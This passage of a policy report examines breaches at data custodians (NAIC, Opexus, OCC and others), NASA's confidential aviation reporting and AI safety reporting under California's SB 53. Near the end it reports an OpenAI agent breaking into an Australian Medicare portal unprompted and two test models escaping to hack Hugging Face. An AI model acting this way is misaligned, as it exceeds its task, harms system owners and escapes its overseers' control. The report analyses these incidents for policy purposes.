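That description may be a little strong. The NAIC let insurers prepare their second-quarter reports, due on 15 August, with ratings frozen as of 17 June, and said the reports should not be late. Designations that its own analysts assigned were not affected. But under this workaround, an investment downgraded in the last two weeks of June could appear in the quarter's reports with its old grade.

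Most of the stolen data may have been public already, yet regulators went two months without fresh designations for many investments. The rating agencies had to decide whether to keep sending data before anyone knew what the intruder had taken, and they waited for outside assurance that the systems were safe. An organization that holds confidential data can lose the cooperation of those who supply it, even when the breach later turns out to be fairly mild.

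### Insurers' objections to the central store

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, acknowledged that criminals had targeted the NAIC and that nobody is immune, but criticised how the NAIC handled data and the incident. It called for a "concerted effort" to assess the risk of keeping so much data in one place, according to Hemenway (2026), in *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online*.

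Mitchell Williams reports that insurers worried a breach at the NAIC might require them to notify their state commissioners. A model law that the NAIC wrote for states to adopt requires insurers to give this notice within 72 hours of determining that a security incident has involved non-public information. Insurers could not inspect the NAIC's systems, so they had to ask it for enough detail to work out whether they had to report.

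The firm also asks whether the NAIC should destroy data after passing it to the states, instead of keeping it indefinitely. Deletion would do little to protect financial statements that anyone can buy, but it would limit the loss of confidential material in a future breach. The states would then hold the only official copies, so the benefit depends on whether 50 insurance departments can protect their files better than one association can. This breach did not reach their systems, but that is weak evidence of how secure they would be as the main target.

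### What Opexus holds for federal agencies

Opexus is a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them on servers in Virginia. *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, describes two of the company's main products: FOIAXpress, which handles requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and eCASE, which manages audits and investigations, including those of inspectors general. Opexus also ran the public portal of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), where people file complaints of workplace discrimination.

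Agencies use FOIAXpress to black out the parts of a document that the law lets them withhold, which requires the complete document. If an agency redacts a company's trade secrets in software that a contractor hosts, the contractor may well hold the unredacted version.

### How the Akhter twins came to work there

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, had pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and hacking offences. Sohaib had been a contractor at the State Department, where he took passport and visa records, including those of a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers had also planned to install a device to give them remote access to the department's systems and use it to make and sell false passports and visas. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months, and Sohaib to two years.

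Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Its background checks covered only the previous seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. Both men had pleaded guilty more than eight years before they were hired. CyberScoop noted that a search for their names easily turned up press coverage of their crimes. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him expecting his security clearances to come through. They never did, and he said the company kept moving him from task to task.

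Their past came to light when Opexus wanted to assign Sohaib to the inspector general's office at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The work would have given him access to sensitive bank data, so the FDIC ran its own check, found the convictions and warned Opexus about both brothers.

By then they had misused their access. On 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked his brother for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's portal. Sohaib got it by querying the EEOC's database, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. This suggests that the system stored at least some passwords in readable or easily recoverable form. Someone then used the password to get into the complainant's email.

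### An hour on 18 February 2025

Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting on the afternoon of 18 February. It disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's working. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what prosecutors say happened next:

- At 4:55 p.m. Sohaib tried to connect to the network and failed. Muneeb connected and told him so.
- Between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m. Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information, including one that belonged to the Department of Homeland Security.
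- At 4:59 p.m. he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.
- Between 6:22 and 6:28 p.m. he copied about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive.

Sohaib then emailed dozens of federal employees who worked with Opexus. He warned them that the company employed other people without clearances and that everyone used the same username and password to reach its databases. He was not a reliable source, but the FBI widened its investigation to cover his claims.

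Claims Journal puts the number of deleted databases at a little over 30, a figure from an early report by the security firm Mandiant. Prosecutors used the later figure of 96 at Sohaib's trial.

### Which agencies lost data

Opexus has not published a full list of the agencies affected. The indictment names Homeland Security, the EEOC and the IRS, and Mandiant found that Muneeb had also deleted a database belonging to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Several agencies told Bloomberg that they had lost all the records requests they received over four days in February. The gap at the Export-Import Bank lasted a month. Inspectors general from 15 agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Health and Human Services, helped the investigators from the FDIC and Homeland Security, though their help does not prove that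 each agency lost data.

Opexus says it helped customers restore their data, but its internal investigation found that some of it was permanently lost. Deleting a complaint or safety report does not expose what the sender wrote, as a leak would, but it may leave the agency without the evidence it needs to act.

The most serious alleged theft concerns the IRS. Prosecutors accused Muneeb of stealing tax information on at least 450 people and at least 100 confidential reports about weaknesses in how other agencies protect tax data. An attacker could use such reports to choose which agencies to target first. Muneeb later pleaded guilty to other counts, but not to this charge of theft of government records.

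Opexus also inaccurately told agencies there was "no evidence" that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant had found the 1,805 files copied to the USB drive. Security staff at one affected agency wrote that the contradiction raised serious concerns about the company's honesty. Like the insurers after the NAIC breach, the agencies depended on their supplier to tell them what data had been taken.

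### The prosecution

Federal agents seized the brothers' devices in March 2025 but did not arrest them until 3 December. According to the indictment, Muneeb had copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network and stored them in several places, including a cloud account. He tried them on other websites and got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. Prosecutors say that two days before his arrest, he used stolen details to book a flight with one victim's airline miles.

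Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* (2026). On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of trafficking in a password, illegally possessing firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department first gave 9 September as his sentencing date. Its case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't name the brother. Neither man's sentence seems to have become public by early December.

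### Vetting and its limits

The NAIC could not have discovered the flaw in early June, when Oracle itself did not know about it. Opexus could have avoided its breach by searching for the brothers' names online before hiring them. It could also have prevented the deletions by disabling Muneeb's account when it fired him, as it did with Sohaib's, but that would not have protected the EEOC complainant whose password the brothers had already taken.

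Opexus told CyberScoop that its checks had been consistent with government and industry standards, but accepted that it should have done more. If the checks did meet those standards, the standards are too weak for screening people who can open and delete the files of dozens of agencies. Opexus was certified under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, which requires contractors to have a staff screening policy. Opexus had such a policy and still hired the Akhters. Agencies could tell from the certification that Opexus screened its staff, but not that the screening ignored anything more than seven years old.

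The FDIC caught the problem because it did its own check before giving Sohaib access to its data. Many agencies had files on Opexus's servers by then, and each could reasonably have assumed that Opexus or another customer had checked the company's engineers. An agency that shares a supplier with 45 others needs to know who can reach its files, including people never assigned to its work.

Even so, better checks would still miss an insider with a clean record, such as the IRS contractor Charles Littlejohn.

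Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, asked Opexus in early 2026 how it screens new staff, whether it re-checks existing staff and which agencies the breach had affected, according to the committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* (2026). By then, the people who had hired the Akhter twins no longer worked at the company, and it had extended its standard background check to ten years. A ten-year check would have found the twins' 2015 convictions in 2023, but would miss them if the twins applied today.

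## A reporting system that protects its reporters: NASA's aviation safety reports

NASA, the US space agency, has a much better record of protecting confidential reports than Opexus or the IRS. Since 1976 its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected accounts of errors and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

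### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

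The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme in 1975 to collect such warnings itself. It received few, because the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their certificates. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA promised immunity to those who took part but withdrew the promise after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it gave up the scheme.

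In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which studied human error in aviation but had no power to punish anyone for it. The FAA pays for the system, while NASA receives and analyses the reports. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's later explanation that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

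Reporting rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The FAA had already decided to waive penalties in 1975, so much of the rise probably came from the change in who received the reports. But pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, and nobody can separate the two effects.

### What happens to a report

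The reporter describes the event on a paper or online form. The top of the form, called the ID strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *Electronic Report Submission (ERS)* page advises people not to save the finished report on a shared computer, such as one at work.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because those reports do not stay confidential. It also looks for urgent hazards, and if it finds one, it removes the identifying details and alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, including 36 in February 2026.

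Analysts, among them retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, then classify the report. They combine reports of the same event into one record, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter. In 1979 about 16 per cent of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70 per cent of the people they tried to call.

NASA then stamps the ID strip with the date and posts it back to the reporter. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA neither makes nor keeps a copy of the strip unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. In the early years, NASA aimed to finish removing identities within 72 hours of receiving a report, and destroyed the original form 45 days after filing it. After returning the strip, NASA has no contact details for the reporter and cannot ask further questions.

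Analysts also delete anything in the text that could identify the reporter or the other people and companies involved. The pilots' and controllers' organisations would not support the system in 1976 until the FAA agreed to leave airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Those details could have helped someone work out who had been flying.

Some of the edited reports, including the reporters' own narratives, go into a public database. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20 per cent, while AOPA reported in 2018 that about 7 per cent appeared online. NASA does not verify what the reporters say, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

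### Limits on the FAA

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for information that might identify anyone involved, and NASA promises not to provide it. The FAA may still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw the same mistake on radar.

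In that situation, having filed a report can spare the pilot a penalty. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

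Pilots who want the waiver show the FAA their returned ID strip as proof that they filed a report, so NASA doesn't need to keep a list of names.

These protections don't cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The reports still carry the reporter's name, and the FAA may use them in enforcement. Connell notes in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* that the ten-day filing period often ends before officials have decided whether an event was an accident. NASA advises reporters, "When in doubt, fill it out", but someone who does so after a borderline event could be giving the FAA a signed account of an accident.

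### The dispute over the waiver

Until 1979 one report extended the waiver to everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA could ask NASA whether anyone had filed one. That year Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver while keeping the reports confidential. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

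Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. The FAA then agreed to keep the waiver but limit it to people who had filed a report themselves and could prove it. The change also improved confidentiality because the FAA no longer had a reason to ask NASA whether a report existed.

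Eisenbraun worried that people who had lost their protection would stop reporting. Some may have, but the total kept growing. NASA had been receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change. It received more than 34,000 in 1998 and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. Increased air traffic and online forms must account for some of that growth, but narrowing the waiver clearly did not cause the system to fail. The near-miss scheme had collapsed when the FAA withdrew immunity, but its reporters also had to send their accounts directly to the FAA.

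### How far to trust the record

The FAA stated in a 2021 circular that there has been "no breach of confidentiality" under NASA's management. Connell made the same claim after 470,000 reports, and NASA repeated it after 1.4 million. These assurances all come from NASA, which runs the system, or the FAA, which pays for it. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed ASRS in a report that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 1994, but neither the FAA's circular nor NASA's anniversary account cites an outside audit to support the claim.

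The claim is still fairly believable. A pilot whom the FAA had punished because of a confidential report would have had good reason to complain, and probably a union to help, but no such case seems to have come to light in 50 years. A quiet intrusion like the one at the OCC would be harder to rule out, but it would also yield less. If NASA follows its own rules, an intruder would find names only on reports of crimes and accidents and on those its analysts had not finished processing. OPM, by contrast, still had full files on people who had left government.

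Destroying the names also protects reporters if the government later changes its policy. The IRS still had immigrants' addresses when it dropped its policy of not sharing them with ICE. A future head of the FAA could try to repeal the ban on using reports in enforcement, but NASA could not hand over names it no longer had.

### When the details identify the reporter

NASA faced this risk with a different project, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Between 2001 and 2004, a contractor for the project carried out roughly 30,000 interviews with pilots about safety events. The pilots were promised anonymity but, unlike people who report to ASRS, had no waiver of penalties.

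The Associated Press revealed in October 2007 that NASA had refused a Freedom of Information Act request for the survey results, arguing in part that their release could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. Congress then demanded the data, and NASA published part of it on New Year's Eve. NASA had first told the contractor to remove identifying information because it feared that the answers could reveal particular pilots or airlines, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). Representative Bart Gordon, whose committee had asked for the data, called the edited version "almost worthless for analysis" (Claims Journal, 2008).

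The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, shared NASA's worry about confidentiality, although NASA's concern for the airlines' business casts some doubt on its stated concern for the pilots. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) also found that decisions made to protect pilots' privacy had complicated the analysis, and suggested that a future survey might let pilots link events to particular aircraft. It pointed out that other agencies had found ways to give sensitive data to appropriate researchers, so that they did not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing data of no use.

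### How well the model suits AI safety reports

The largest airline pilots' union had 60,000 members in 2008, so a report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of a large number of people. At an AI developer, perhaps six people know that an unreleased model did badly on a particular test. If one of them reports it, the other five and their manager may guess who it was, even if the recipient has deleted the name. An analyst could make the report vague enough to have come from any of several hundred employees, but a regulator would then learn little it could act on.

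NASA can also publish what it receives, because other pilots benefit from reading about a hazard. Publishing works less well for information that could help an attacker. ASRS received a growing number of reports about aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter published by the National Academies, describes a project to create a separate channel for them. An AI safety report that explains how to get round a model's safeguards poses the same difficulty. Unlike NASA in most cases, the recipient has to keep the content itself secret for as long as it holds the report. OPM and the OCC failed to do this with the information they held.

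The reporters also face different dangers. NASA (2021) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. Many of its reporters describe their own mistakes, and the FAA can promise not to punish them for those mistakes. An AI company employee who reports their employer is more likely to fear being fired or sued, and a regulator's promise to waive its own penalties would not protect against either.

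A regulator loses evidence when it erases the records of who its reporters are. The loss matters little when a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, because the FAA can send someone to look at it. It matters much more if the regulator has to decide whether a company concealed a dangerous test result, since it may need to question the reporter again months later. When the law requires companies to report, the regulator must also know which company sent each report to check that they are complying.

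NASA's separation of the body that receives reports from the one that enforces the rules would be easier to copy. NASA already runs a similar system for railways, and says the health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity professions have developed their own. For AI, a body without enforcement powers could take reports from employees, ask any questions within a few weeks and then destroy their contact details. Like NASA, it could send each employee a dated receipt, which might help someone who is later fired prove that the report came first. But it would need to decide in advance which reports to pass on with the employee's name. If it copied NASA's exceptions for crimes and accidents, employees reporting the most serious AI incidents might get no protection.

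## How often agencies lose data and what the cases share

The breaches at OPM, the OCC and the other custodians are well documented because they were unusually large or embarrassing, so they cannot show how often agencies lose data in an ordinary year. The best starting point for estimating that rate is the number of security incidents US agencies report under FISMA, the federal information security law.

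### The official counts

Federal agencies reported 32,211 cyber incidents in fiscal year 2023, or about 88 a day. That was 9.9 per cent more than the year before, according to *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024).

The total covers much more than break-ins. Under FISMA, an incident is anything that unlawfully endangers information or a computer system, or that violates a security policy. The White House budget office listed rule-breaking by authorised users among the causes. Each incident counts once regardless of size, so an employee who emails one spreadsheet home adds as much to the total as a foreign intelligence service that copies millions of files. The number of major incidents is closer to what worries people who submit confidential material, but it could still miss the theft of one company's secrets.

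The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has treated federal computer security as a government-wide high-risk area since 1997, according to its *Cybersecurity*. Between 2010 and May 2024, GAO made 1,610 public recommendations on the subject, and agencies had yet to carry out 567 of them, about 35 per cent.

Progress since then looks slow where GAO has checked. In May 2025 it had 39 priority recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security, on computer security and other subjects. By July 2026 the department had carried out five, according to GAO (2026). GAO closed two more as no longer valid and added seven, which brought the total back to 39. At the State Department, GAO (2026) counted 95 open recommendations on technology and security in January, and classed 71 of them as sensitive.

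Cloud services are a particular weakness. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than three-quarters of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing theirs. The Homeland Security inspector general found that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that set the deadline, has no power to make agencies comply. GAO's June review, *Cybersecurity* (2026), found that some agencies did not fully monitor their cloud security or had no written plan for responding to an incident.

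Encryption may also protect old files for less time than agencies expect, because a thief can copy an encrypted file now and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt it. This risk matters most for records that an agency keeps for decades. None of 24 agencies had fully addressed selected practices for adopting encryption that can withstand future quantum computers (Alder, 2026, *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*).

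All these audits measure defences rather than leaks. The OCC had good ratings while an intruder was reading its email, and an agency with many open recommendations may have lost nothing. Agencies also dispute the findings. In October 2026 an inspector general found "foundational" weaknesses in the security programme of the understaffed Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the audit lacked context and overlooked "significant improvements", as Bracken (2026) reported in *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says*.

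### What the counts leave out

Counts of reported breaches leave out those that agencies have not yet noticed. The OCC intrusion began in May 2023, but the OCC did not discover it until February 2025, so the count of 32,211 for the fiscal year in which it began cannot have included it. A White House report issued three years after the OPM breach found that many agencies could not tell when hackers were stealing large amounts of their data, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Agencies' monitoring may have improved since then, but the OCC case shows that a long intrusion can still go unnoticed.

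Reporting is also uneven. An agency that watches its network closely will find more incidents than a careless one and look worse in the statistics, so a 9.9 per cent rise could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. Australia's figures have the same problem. Businesses and government agencies there reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the Australian National Audit Office. But IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reported that the same auditors found critical deficiencies in how Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, handled breach notifications.

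In Australia, government agencies accounted for 13 per cent of the breaches reported between January and June 2025, behind health at 18 per cent and finance at 14 per cent, according to Information Age's *Software dev accidentally leaks Australian govt documents*. Attacks caused 59 per cent of breaches across all sectors and human error 37 per cent. The sector shares do not account for how many organisations each sector has or how many files they hold, so they do not show whether a file is safer with a government agency than with a hospital.

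The American count also lacks a denominator, because nobody publishes the number of submissions that federal agencies hold. A single incident can also involve one file or 21.5 million. A company deciding whether to send a report therefore cannot work out the chance that it will leak, or fairly compare the agency's record with its own. The counts are still good evidence that security failures at agencies are routine.

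### Four more incidents

Four recent incidents at other agencies widen the sample, although they too are known only because somebody noticed them.

A contractor exposed passwords belonging to CISA, the agency that is due to collect companies' reports of cyberattacks. In November 2025 the contractor created a public page called "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026), the page contained credentials for many internal systems and for the agency's accounts on Amazon's cloud service for government. A security researcher tested some of the keys and found that they gave high-level access to three of those accounts.

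The security firm GitGuardian had already sent the contractor several automated warnings, according to VPN Central's *CISA contractor-linked GitHub leak exposed AWS GovCloud credentials and internal secrets*. When these had no effect, the firm contacted the journalist Brian Krebs and then CISA, and the page went offline on 15 May 2026, six months after it appeared. *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed on Public GitHub* (Asokan, 2026) quotes a CISA statement that the agency acted "within moments" of hearing about it. But a week later, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that CISA was still struggling to cancel the credentials. Both accounts can be true, since removing a page is much quicker than replacing the passwords to dozens of systems. The security vendor Aviatrix reports that the investigation found no misuse of the credentials outside CISA.

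The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO) detected an intrusion on 11 August 2025 and disclosed it a week later, according to the financial technology association NCFA. But only in January 2026 did CIRO establish that a phishing attack had affected about 750,000 investors, and victims waited five months for a letter. The stolen data may have included incomes, social insurance numbers and account statements, Claims Journal reported. CIRO had gathered this material while investigating misconduct, checking compliance and monitoring markets, so many of the investors had probably never dealt with it directly. CIRO's review took more than 9,000 hours and found no evidence of misuse, according to its *Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization update regarding unauthorized access*.

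The environment regulator in New South Wales, Australia (NSW EPA), kept confidential licensing documents in the same system as a public register. An outsider accessed them on 28 June 2025, and the regulator found out on 20 February 2026, according to its *POEO register data breach in February* (2026). The documents concerned licences for dangerous goods, radiation and pesticides, and some dated from 2011. Their personal details, including names and postal addresses, had been available since 2015, according to the regulator's *Data Breach Public Notification Register*. In June 2026 an outsider opened a folder of contaminated-land records that the regulator had made public by mistake. The regulator noticed within two weeks, according to its *Public notification for spatial server data breach*.

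At least four employees of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) emailed confidential information to their personal accounts in the 2022/23 financial year. The public learned of this only through a newspaper's freedom of information request, described in Financial News' *FCA warned four staff about sending confidential information to personal emails*. Three received first written warnings, and the fourth, who was already under disciplinary review, received a final one, according to SC Magazine UK's *FCA Issues Warnings over Data Misuse by Employees*. There is no sign that the information went beyond those accounts. In 2019 the FCA published the details of about 1,600 people who had complained about it, according to ITPro's *UK financial regulator rocked by self-inflicted data breach*.

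The FCA emails were probably the most ordinary of the four incidents, because every agency has staff who want to finish work at home, while few will attract spies like those who stole OPM's data.

### The main cases compared

Detection times in the table run from the first known access to its discovery.

| Case | Route | Material held | Time to detection | Who raised the alarm | Who bore the harm | What changed |
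|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | Intrusion | Personnel and clearance files, fingerprints | 20 months for one intruder, 11 for the other | Homeland Security's emergency team, then an OPM contractor | Federal workers, applicants and relatives | Two-factor logins; a new clearance bureau |
| IRS and Littlejohn | Insider | Tax records | Not public; charges came about five years after he began | Not public | Wealthy taxpayers and many businesses | A prison sentence; tighter access |
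| IRS and ICE | Onward sharing | Taxpayers' addresses | None needed, as officials approved it | Nonprofit groups, in court | Immigrants | Court orders against sharing and use |
| EMA | Intrusion | Vaccine data and staff emails | More than a month, according to press accounts | EMA, after logins at odd hours, according to press accounts | Pfizer, BioNTech and EMA | Binding security rules for EU bodies |
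| OCC | Intrusion | Bank examination material in email | 21 months | Microsoft | Banks | New security and technology chiefs; a plan to copy fewer bank files |
| NAIC | Intrusion | Insurers' statements, credit ratings, technical files | About two weeks at most | NAIC | Rating agencies and insurers | Outside security checks before ratings resumed |
| Opexus | Insider | Complaints, records requests, audit files | Weeks | The FDIC, which found old convictions | Complainants and federal agencies | Longer background checks |

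Late detection is the most striking failing the cases share. OPM, the OCC and the New South Wales regulator each took between eight and 21 months to notice an intruder, and OPM, the OCC and CISA all needed a warning from outside. The sample probably exaggerates the usual delay, because an intruder caught on the first day takes little and seldom makes the news. A long delay also keeps the senders of submissions from taking precautions.

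Old records made the losses at OPM, the OCC and the New South Wales regulator larger. A shorter retention period would have reduced all three, even if the intruders had got in just as easily. It would have helped EMA much less, because the most damaging papers taken there were only weeks old.

Many of the people and programs involved also had wider access than their work required. Littlejohn could search a huge tax database, a software account at the OCC could open other people's mailboxes, and credentials in the NAIC's accounting system gave access to data on insurers' investments. Narrowing access is perhaps the most useful remedy, because it limits the damage whether the culprit is a spy, a thief or an employee.

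The motives varied much more, and they affected what happened to the data afterwards. The intruders at OPM appear to have wanted intelligence and never published the files. ShinyHunters wanted money from the NAIC and published the files when it wasn't paid, while Littlejohn wanted the public to read what he took. If a company's submission has not appeared online, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has taken it. A competitor or a foreign government would have good reason to keep quiet about having it.

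Better patching would have prevented few of these losses. The NAIC breach is the only one in the table that certainly began with a software flaw, and Oracle had not yet released a fix for it. Press accounts suggest that intruders also exploited a flaw at EMA. The OCC has not explained how its intruder took over the account. Littlejohn, the Akhter twins and the officials who sent addresses to ICE all used access their employers had given them.

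Criminal penalties did not deter Littlejohn or the Akhters, and they do little to deter hackers abroad or officials who have been told that a transfer is legal. The FCA employees may have used email because it was convenient, and software that blocks such messages would probably work better than the threat of prison.

### AI and the pressure on agencies in 2026

American agencies suffered a series of breaches in late 2026. On 24 November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives banks' confidential reports of suspicious activity, announced that an intruder had reached some of its systems. Investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached the main databases of bank filings or company owners (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). FinCEN still had to take some systems offline and extend deadlines for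 the banks affected.

The same day, news broke that hackers had stolen unclassified information from the CIA and at least two other spy agencies. The hackers in the CIA breaches allegedly used Artex, a Chinese-made platform that can automate several stages of an intrusion with any large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Nobody has publicly connected Artex to the FinCEN breach. Greig also lists attacks during the year on the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but we can't tell from the list how many depended on AI.

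Tools like Artex reduce the skill and labour an attack requires, so an agency too obscure to interest a skilled team may still be worth attacking. AI also helps defenders. At a House hearing on 1 December, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said the Fed was working closely with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI models to find and repair flaws. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said his agency had hired new security and technology chiefs and was taking a "critical eye" to its public-facing portals. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously enough, according to Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. When both sides can find flaws quickly, whoever acts first has the advantage, so agencies that miss deadlines for basic cloud security are badly placed.

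Well-meaning insiders can now also lose data by entering it into AI tools. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about people involved in a flood housing programme to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included personal and health information, according to teiss' *NSW Reconstruction Authority reports data breach*.

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian website that publishes Medicare statistics, although nobody had told it to. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the break-in happened on 19 June, after the agent had failed to get non-public data from another government body. The agent found a way to run commands on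 the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

The harm seems to have been slight. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the agent got in through a weakness that a hostile intruder could also have used, and Services Australia learned of it only because OpenAI reported it.

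That report was slow to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

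In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists one recommendation as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Such a rule might have brought the warning weeks earlier. Under it, developers would also regularly send public bodies descriptions of unrepaired security holes, like the description that sat unread in the Services Australia inbox.

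## Who receives AI safety reports and how well they are protected

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to send safety reports to a named public body, so developers there do not have to send a warning to an inbox for public tips, as OpenAI did in Australia. California collects short reports and summaries, while the European Commission's AI Office receives detailed accounts of each powerful model's dangers and the defences around it. The US federal government and Britain depend more on testing bodies that developers cooperate with voluntarily.

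### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Most of the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires.

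| Submission | Sender | Recipient | Deadline | May the state pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Any frontier developer | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | Yes |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Any frontier developer | Any suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | SB 53 sets no rule for recipients such as the police |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Not mentioned |
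| Employee report | Staff who work on the most serious risks | The Attorney General or a federal authority | None | Yes |

Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES.

An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A competitor would probably learn little from this, though a leak could embarrass the developer or show an attacker which safeguard had failed. The internal-use summaries may be more valuable because they could reveal how capable an unreleased model is. They cover models that a company runs for its own purposes, sometimes before the public knows the models exist.

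SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, and most of its definitions require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

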